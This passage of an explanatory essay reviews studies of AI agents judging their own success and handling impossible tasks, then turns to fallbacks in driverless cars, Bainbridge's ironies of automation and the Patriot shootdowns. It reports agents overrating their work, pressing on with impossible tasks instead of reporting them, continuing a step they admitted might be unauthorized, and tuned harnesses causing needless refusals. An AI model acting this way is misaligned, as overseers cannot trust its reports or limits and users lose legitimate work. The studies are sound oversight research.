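| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 37 | −10 | 34 | 20 |

Reviewers using GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, about twice the actual rate of 35%. With 100 tasks, chance could move the actual rate by about 9 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

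Confidence was lower three quarters of the way through a task, whether the task succeeded or failed, although the estimates made at that point look the best. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell over the course of 71% of tasks, and Opus 4.5's fell over the course of 97%. At each stage, average confidence on successful tasks was within 5 points of the average on failed ones. Stopping the work whenever confidence fell would have ended nearly all of Opus 4.5's tasks, including those that succeeded.

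Seeing the finished solution didn't help the models tell successes from failures either. AUROC went from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Opus 4.5. The 95% intervals are wide (for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after), so these differences could be due to chance. But AUROC fell for all three models, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

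One of their examples fits this explanation. A solution that was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier added one sensible line to a list of fields, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25%, after finding that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

Barkan and colleagues got a different result for some models. Four of their ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting an answer than after their first step. Several Claude Sonnet models also improved when they reflected on their answer, but only after getting worse in the later steps. The models in this experiment had done the work themselves and could look back over all of it, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw only another agent's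 finished solution. Strictly, the Kaddour study measures how well a model judges work by another copy of itself, which limits what it shows about self-knowledge.

Asking several models wouldn't have helped much because, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

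### Correcting the average

Developers can remove a consistent overestimate without changing the model. If tasks given about a 75% chance of success actually succeed 35% of the time, developers can replace 75% with 35%. Kaddour and colleagues did this for the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer with *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth curve from stated to actual success rates. The expected calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to 1. The reviewer looking for bugs had an error of 30 points.

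On new tasks, the error would probably be larger than 1 point, because Kaddour and colleagues don't mention fitting the curve on separate tasks, and a success rate measured on 100 tasks is typically off by about 5 points. The correction would still remove most of the overestimate on tasks of the same kind.

The correction wouldn't improve discrimination, however, because the curve keeps the estimates in the same order. The AUROC would stay at only 0.58. If the scores for successes and failures each followed a bell curve of the same width, about two thirds of tasks would get corrected estimates between about 29% (one standard deviation below the average) and about 41% (one standard deviation above).

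An engineer could then plan for about 35 solutions in a batch of 100 to work, but she would still have to check nearly all of them to find out which ones do.

Looking for bugs may help models distinguish successes from failures, as well as lowering their average estimates. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's estimates by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Opus 4.5's by 8 and 16, but with so few tasks neither difference was statistically significant. It reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by nearly the same amount for successes and failures (11 and 12 points), which subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate could do for less money. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

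Like temperature scaling, the correction depends on the tasks staying the same. A curve fitted on tasks where an agent succeeds 35% of the time will produce estimates that are far too low if the agent moves to easier tasks and succeeds 70% of the time.

Small models also have trouble choosing between their own solutions. Suvarna and colleagues gave models 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and had them pick the one most likely to be correct. On the easier set of tasks, random choice would succeed 42% of the time. Perfect choice would succeed only 85% of the time, because some tasks had no correct attempt. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% and GLM-5.2 reached 65%. In one task, only one of the 32 attempts was correct, but Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of them correct. So more attempts make a small model more likely to produce a correct solution, but it often won't recognize which one is correct.

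### Newer models rating their own runs

Overestimation is no longer universal. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents had to write a program that behaves like an existing one, without seeing its source code. Each agent then rated its work from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the rating with the share of hidden tests that its program passed.

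Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their ratings had little relation to how well they did on each task. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, with self-ratings in the mid-90s on several runs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 mostly rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on each of two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

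The change from Opus 4.8 overrating its work to Opus 5 underrating it could come entirely from Opus 5 writing better programs, rather than judging them better. Opus 4.8 passed 65.1% of the tests on average, while Opus 5 passed 96.8% in the later round. An agent that always rated its work at 85% would be about 20 points too high in the first case and 12 points too low in the second. On the one reported task where both newer models did very badly, both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. That single case suggests that Opus 5 can still overrate itself badly when its work goes wrong.

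In the main experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 predicted how long they would take on 222 tasks. Most of their predictions were too long, and Sol's were about three times too long on average. The agents therefore did not overestimate themselves in every respect, since a general tendency to do so would have made the predictions too short.

### Recognizing a limit and acting on it

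Some tasks are impossible for anyone because something is missing or the requirements conflict. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered solvable command-line tasks to make them impossible. For example, an agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The correct response was to stop and report the problem.

An agent running on GPT-5.5 attempted 64 such tasks. It identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4%) but responded correctly in only 26 (40.6%). A correct response required the agent to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason.

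Some of those failures may be harmless, as when the agent explains the problem but does not follow the prescribed procedure for abandoning the task. The gap of almost 44 points is therefore an upper estimate of how often the agent recognized that a task was impossible and tried to finish it anyway.

This seems to conflict with the contract experiment, in which models' decisions followed their estimates. The results probably differ because Barkan and colleagues asked for a decision each time. A model offered a contract has to accept or decline it, so it is clear when to use the estimate, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to interrupt its own work without being asked. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems after their testers wrongly assumed that the test environment was closed off. In one case, Chen and colleagues note, an agent acknowledged that a step might be unauthorized,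 but the activity continued.

Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. They used an automatic search to change the *harness*, the instructions and control software that turn a model into an agent. One search rewarded only correct responses to impossible tasks. The share of impossible tasks answered correctly rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command-line tasks used for the search.

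The same method was much less successful on new tasks. In a simulated shop that handles requests such as exchanges, the agent with the tuned harness responded correctly to 8 of 32 new impossible requests, the same number as before tuning. Of 32 requests that could be met, it completed 9, down from 19. Chen and colleagues ran each request only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the search didn't reward success on requests that could be met, so it could select changes that made the agent worse at them.

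A second search rewarded both correct refusals and completed tasks. In the shop, the resulting harness met 19 of the 32 requests that could be met, the same as before tuning. It responded correctly to 10 of the impossible requests, up from 8, but that increase is too small to count as a reliable improvement.

On new command-line tasks that could be done, the harness tuned only to refuse solved 55.6%, while the harness from the other search solved 63.7%. The first wrongly refused 4.4% of these tasks and the second 0.7%, so needless refusals account for less than half of the difference in tasks solved. The rest came from tasks that the agent attempted and failed, which a developer who checked only the refusal rate would miss.

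Better judgement didn't guarantee better work either. Chen and colleagues separately asked the agents how likely it was that each request in the shop could be met. The harness tuned only for refusals raised the AUROC of these answers from 0.63 to 0.86, but it completed far fewer requests. The command-line agent already scored 0.89 before tuning, much higher than the 0.5 to 0.65 that Kaddour and colleagues found for predictions of success. The tasks differ, but noticing that records are missing is probably easier than predicting one's own mistakes.

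Chen and colleagues also found that a harness can make an agent look better than it is. They built a harness that automatically wrote the notice abandoning the task, based on the state of the environment. It produced valid notices for 53 of the 64 impossible tasks, but the agent wrote none of them. An automatic stop like this may protect users well enough, but it provides no evidence of the agent's judgement.

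A simpler approach is to ask the agent to reconsider. In the shop, one neutral challenge led it to correct 57.9% of its wrong judgements about whether a request could be met and abandon only 2.5% of its right ones. The challenge also led it to needlessly refuse 3.5% of the requests it had rightly judged possible. Part of the improvement may come from information the agent gathered after the challenge. On the command-line tasks, where the researchers measured the effect differently, the challenge fixed none of the failures.

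The hardest tasks were those where the obstacle appeared only after the agent had started, such as an order that turned out to belong to another customer. These tasks are the closest to unforeseen situations, because the agent has good reason to begin and must change its plan later. The agent handled none of the 11 new shop requests of this kind correctly, either before tuning or with the two tuned harnesses.

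## What happens when control passes to a fallback or a person

A program that declines to answer a question can stop there, but a car travelling at 40 miles per hour keeps moving after its software stops controlling it, so something else has to take over. This *fallback* may be a simpler program, a safe state such as standing still, or a person. Designers make assumptions about the fallback, as they do about the main program, and because the fallback rarely acts, a false assumption about it can go unnoticed for a long time.

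### How driverless cars state their limits

Developers of driverless cars write down the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as the roads, area, speeds and weather. These conditions are the car's *operational design domain*, a term that appears in a 2016 US federal policy and in J3016, the engineering association SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving.

Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, had such a domain in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber allowed the cars to drive themselves at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads that it had mapped. The domain excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness.

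Software and a person shared responsibility for checking these conditions. The software started only on a mapped route and kept comparing the surroundings with the map during the drive. If the car was about to leave the mapped area, an alarm sounded. If the operator in the driver's seat didn't take over, a second alarm sounded and the car gradually slowed. The operator had to watch the weather. If she hadn't noticed that the rain had become heavy, the car would presumably have kept driving.

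An operator who checks whether driving conditions are permitted can be inattentive, and software that relies on a map for this check repeats the map's mistakes. Even a correct check shows only that the listed conditions hold, and an unforeseen event can happen on a permitted road in permitted weather. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe happened on a mapped road, in dry weather and within the 45 mph limit.

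When a car can't continue, it usually falls back to what J3016 calls a *minimal risk condition*. The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that this name is misleading. The term means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk may not be minimal. For example, a car stopped on a railway crossing is in a stable state but could still be hit by a train.

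Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are not taken from the standard.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A red light at a mapped junction | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk |
| **Unknown** | An odd vehicle that nobody thought of but the software handles correctly | A person under the car after a collision that nobody thought of |

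Developers try to make known hazards safe and discover unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable, but they can only estimate how many unknown hazards remain.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), the taxi was travelling at about 19 mph and sent its first braking command only a quarter of a second before it hit her. It stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later it moved off and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

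This second movement was the fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that, after a collision, one part of the software decided whether the car should pull over or stay where it was. The decision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The software located the impact using its record of where nearby objects had been just before. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not recognize this because of a mistake in its map.

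| | What the software had recorded | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pedestrian | Beside the car | In front of it, then underneath |
| Type of collision | Side impact | Frontal impact |
| Position of the car | Not yet at an acceptable stopping place | Already in the outermost lane |

The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body interfered with its wheels, and a check on the car's own condition found that one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. Koopman notes that it could otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software never identified them.

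Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident. Cruise blacked out much of the technical detail, so it isn't clear whether the software estimated how reliable its "side impact" classification was. If it didn't, only the designers overestimated how well it could locate an impact.

Remote workers were available to help, but not in time. They connected to the car from Arizona within five seconds of the impact and saw that it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks a car that has hit something should wait briefly for a remote worker before it moves. He speculates that Cruise may have been reluctant to have its cars wait because it had been heavily criticized when stranded cars blocked traffic. Waiting can also be risky, and after a light scrape on the side, pulling over is probably safer than standing in traffic.

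Exponent faulted the car less for hitting the pedestrian than for moving again afterward. To avoid hitting her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have known something had happened and would not have driven on. Koopman is more critical of the car's driving before the impact. The car had tracked her as she stopped in the next lane, in front of the Nissan, and it didn't slow down when the Nissan hit her.

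Koopman also warns that the published reports probably present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public. This makes the reports' admissions about the fallback more credible.

In its recall report, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rate, the expected number of such collisions over five million miles is between 0.05 and 0.5, and the chance of having none is

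$$e^{-0.5} \approx 61\% \quad\text{to}\quad e^{-0.05} \approx 95\%$$

Every mile tested the main program, but this part of the fallback acted only after collisions, so a clean record was the most likely outcome even with the fault present.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car still in this accident. The recall dealt only with what a car does after a collision. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, was investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

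### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Driverless cars can obstruct traffic if many of them stop at once to wait for a remote worker. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went out. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis put on their hazard lights and stopped before junctions. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

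Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests during a large power cut. The backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

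A remote team of limited size can cope only if requests are spread out. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 cars each send one request every two hours, or five a minute in total, and that ten workers can each answer two a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in 23 years. But if a power failure makes every car need an answer after each 20 minutes of driving, the 600 cars will send 30 requests a minute, and the workers can answer only 20. The backlog will grow until about 200 cars are stopped. The 400 still moving will then send 20 requests a minute, which the workers can keep up with, but each car will wait about ten minutes for an answer.

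As with the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the calculation goes wrong because a single cause affects many cases together. This shared cause also complicates Chow's rule, under which a system should abstain when abstaining is less harmful than risking a mistake, because a confidence threshold that is sensible for one car can be wrong for a whole fleet. Asking for confirmation takes a few seconds on an ordinary day, but in the power cut it could mean minutes in a blocked junction, and every request lengthened the wait for the next car.

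Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the cars could handle a dark signal, but it doesn't give a success rate, because Waymo didn't report how many crossings failed or how long the delays were. The videos that Fortune described confirm that some cars got stuck, but not how many.

Some robotaxis also blocked others. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This may be difficult for remote workers who handle each car separately. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

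Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively". This should reduce requests to remote workers, but it also removes a check on the car's judgement. The importance of that check depends on how often those workers had prevented a mistake, which Waymo did not report.

### What automation leaves to people

Remote workers at least receive a request, but many automated systems depend on a person to watch for trouble and step in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft.

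Designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but they automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes handling the abnormal situations the designers could not work out in advance.

An operator who only monitors a machine loses the practice needed to take over from it. An experienced operator can move an industrial process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills like this decline without use, so after months of monitoring, an expert may perform like a beginner. When he has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and he needs more skill than usual. Operators also forget how the process behaves, which people learn mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time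 depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act before they have learned this.

Monitoring an automated system is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

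As a result, a more reliable program can lead to more accidents. Let $f$ be the rate of failures and $r$ the share that the operator catches. The rate of accidents is

$$f\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose a program fails once every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99% of the failures, leaving one accident per 100,000 miles. An improved program fails only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver, who now has little to do, catches only 85% of the failures. That leaves about one accident per 67,000 miles. These figures are invented, and the improved program would be safer if the driver caught more than 90%. Developers can measure the failure rate from the program's own records, but they have to observe drivers to learn how many failures they catch.

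Bainbridge still saw a role for people in the process. She argued that the system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds also need an automatic response. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People can handle slower failures if they practise regularly. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training operators in general strategies instead of fixed responses. The most successful automated systems may therefore require the most operator training, because they rarely need human intervention.

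### The crash in Tempe

The crash of an Uber test car on 18 March 2018 had most of the features that Bainbridge described. At 9:58 p.m., the car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
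| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected the woman early but did not identify that she was crossing the road. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. It also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from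 the movement of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

Uber's operators had occasionally met pedestrians who crossed roads in this way, and Uber had trained them for it, but its software did not account for such pedestrians. Similarly, other engineers on the Ariane 5 project knew the trajectory that the reused code could not handle.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take over. No alarm sounded in the car when the delay began.

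The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the braking that Uber allowed to prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The Volvo had another fallback, its own emergency braking, but Uber also disabled this during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

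That left the operator, who was streaming a television-style video on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause.

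The half-hour limit on vigilance doesn't fully explain the operator's inattention, because she had set up the phone before the trip began. The NTSB considered prolonged distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop checking a system that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Less than five months earlier, Uber had also cut its crews from two operators to one (Fortune, 2019), so nobody else was in the car to notice that she wasn't watching.

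An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. According to the NTSB, the car could still have stopped in time if the operator had braked as hard as possible about 2 seconds before impact. But the software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alarm would have come too late for her to stop the car. Uber's system therefore relied on the operator to notice emergencies that it detected too late to give her a useful warning.

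Like Cruise, Uber updated its software in response to an accident. The new version kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

### The Patriot shootdowns

An operator can be attentive and still misunderstand the system. In 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft in 11 launches, according to Breaking Defense, a defence news site. The first was a British Tornado, and both crew members died. The Patriots were in automatic mode, in which they fire at apparent threats unless a person stops them.

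Much of Patriot's software came from Safeguard, an earlier system against intercontinental missiles. Safeguard was meant to fire high in the atmosphere, where almost everything on the radar would be hostile and a missed warhead could kill millions. Patriot operated lower down, among friendly aircraft, but its software was still biased towards firing. Neither the operators nor the Army's leaders understood this, and the system's high reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them little reason to doubt it.

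The Army then tried to give people firmer control by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode to keep tracking threats. When a faulty reading indicated an incoming missile, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready". He meant that they should prepare to fire, but doing so reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired and killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18.

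John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A person could have prevented both launches, but that power was of little use to someone who didn't understand what the software would do.

### When people do rescue a failure

Accident reports underrepresent the cases where a human fallback worked, because a successful rescue usually leaves no accident to investigate. The command centre staff who dismissed the Thule alarm were right, and a competent doctor would have noticed that MYCIN's advice on cholera left out fluids. SOHO's operators recovered the spacecraft from two emergencies before they lost contact with it.

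About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car sounded an alarm because its automated system was disengaging, and the operator took control within 3 seconds. She later failed to notice the danger that led to the crash, when no alarm sounded. A single takeover can't establish how reliable she was, but it suggests that a clear request to take over can work even when the operator isn't watching the road.

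There is little other evidence of how well people do as a fallback. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In one, an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which was probably much better than hitting the oncoming vehicle. But a list of crashes leaves out interventions that worked completely. To measure how well people do, a developer would have to count every dangerous failure, including those that nobody noticed and that happened to do no harm.

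The cases suggest three conditions under which a person is a useful fallback. One is that the person has enough time to respond. Exponent puts a driver's response time to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds. In Tempe, full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact, so the operator would have needed a warning 4 to 5 seconds before impact. At that point, the software was classifying the woman as an unknown object or a vehicle outside the car's path. If it had warned the operator about every such object, most of the warnings would have been false alarms, which operators might learn to ignore. For a failure this fast, better automatic braking was a more promising remedy than an earlier warning.

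A person also needs the right information. When the airspeed indicators on Air France flight 447 froze in 2009, the autopilot correctly abstained by disengaging, as its designers intended. But the crew could not work out what had happened or how their actions were affecting the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Igor Cherepinsky, a designer at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted to Breaking Defense that engineers hand control to a person when they don't know how to do something themselves, even if that person may have no chance of success. He preferred an autopilot that keeps monitoring the flight and hands back only tasks the pilot is ready to take.

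The last condition is a suitable rate of requests for help. If many cars need help at once, a remote team can't answer them all, so the developer has to plan for events that affect the whole fleet. If requests are very rare, people lose their skill and attention. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or time in a simulator if that was impractical. Both cost money, and a company is most likely to think it can do without them when nothing appears to be wrong.
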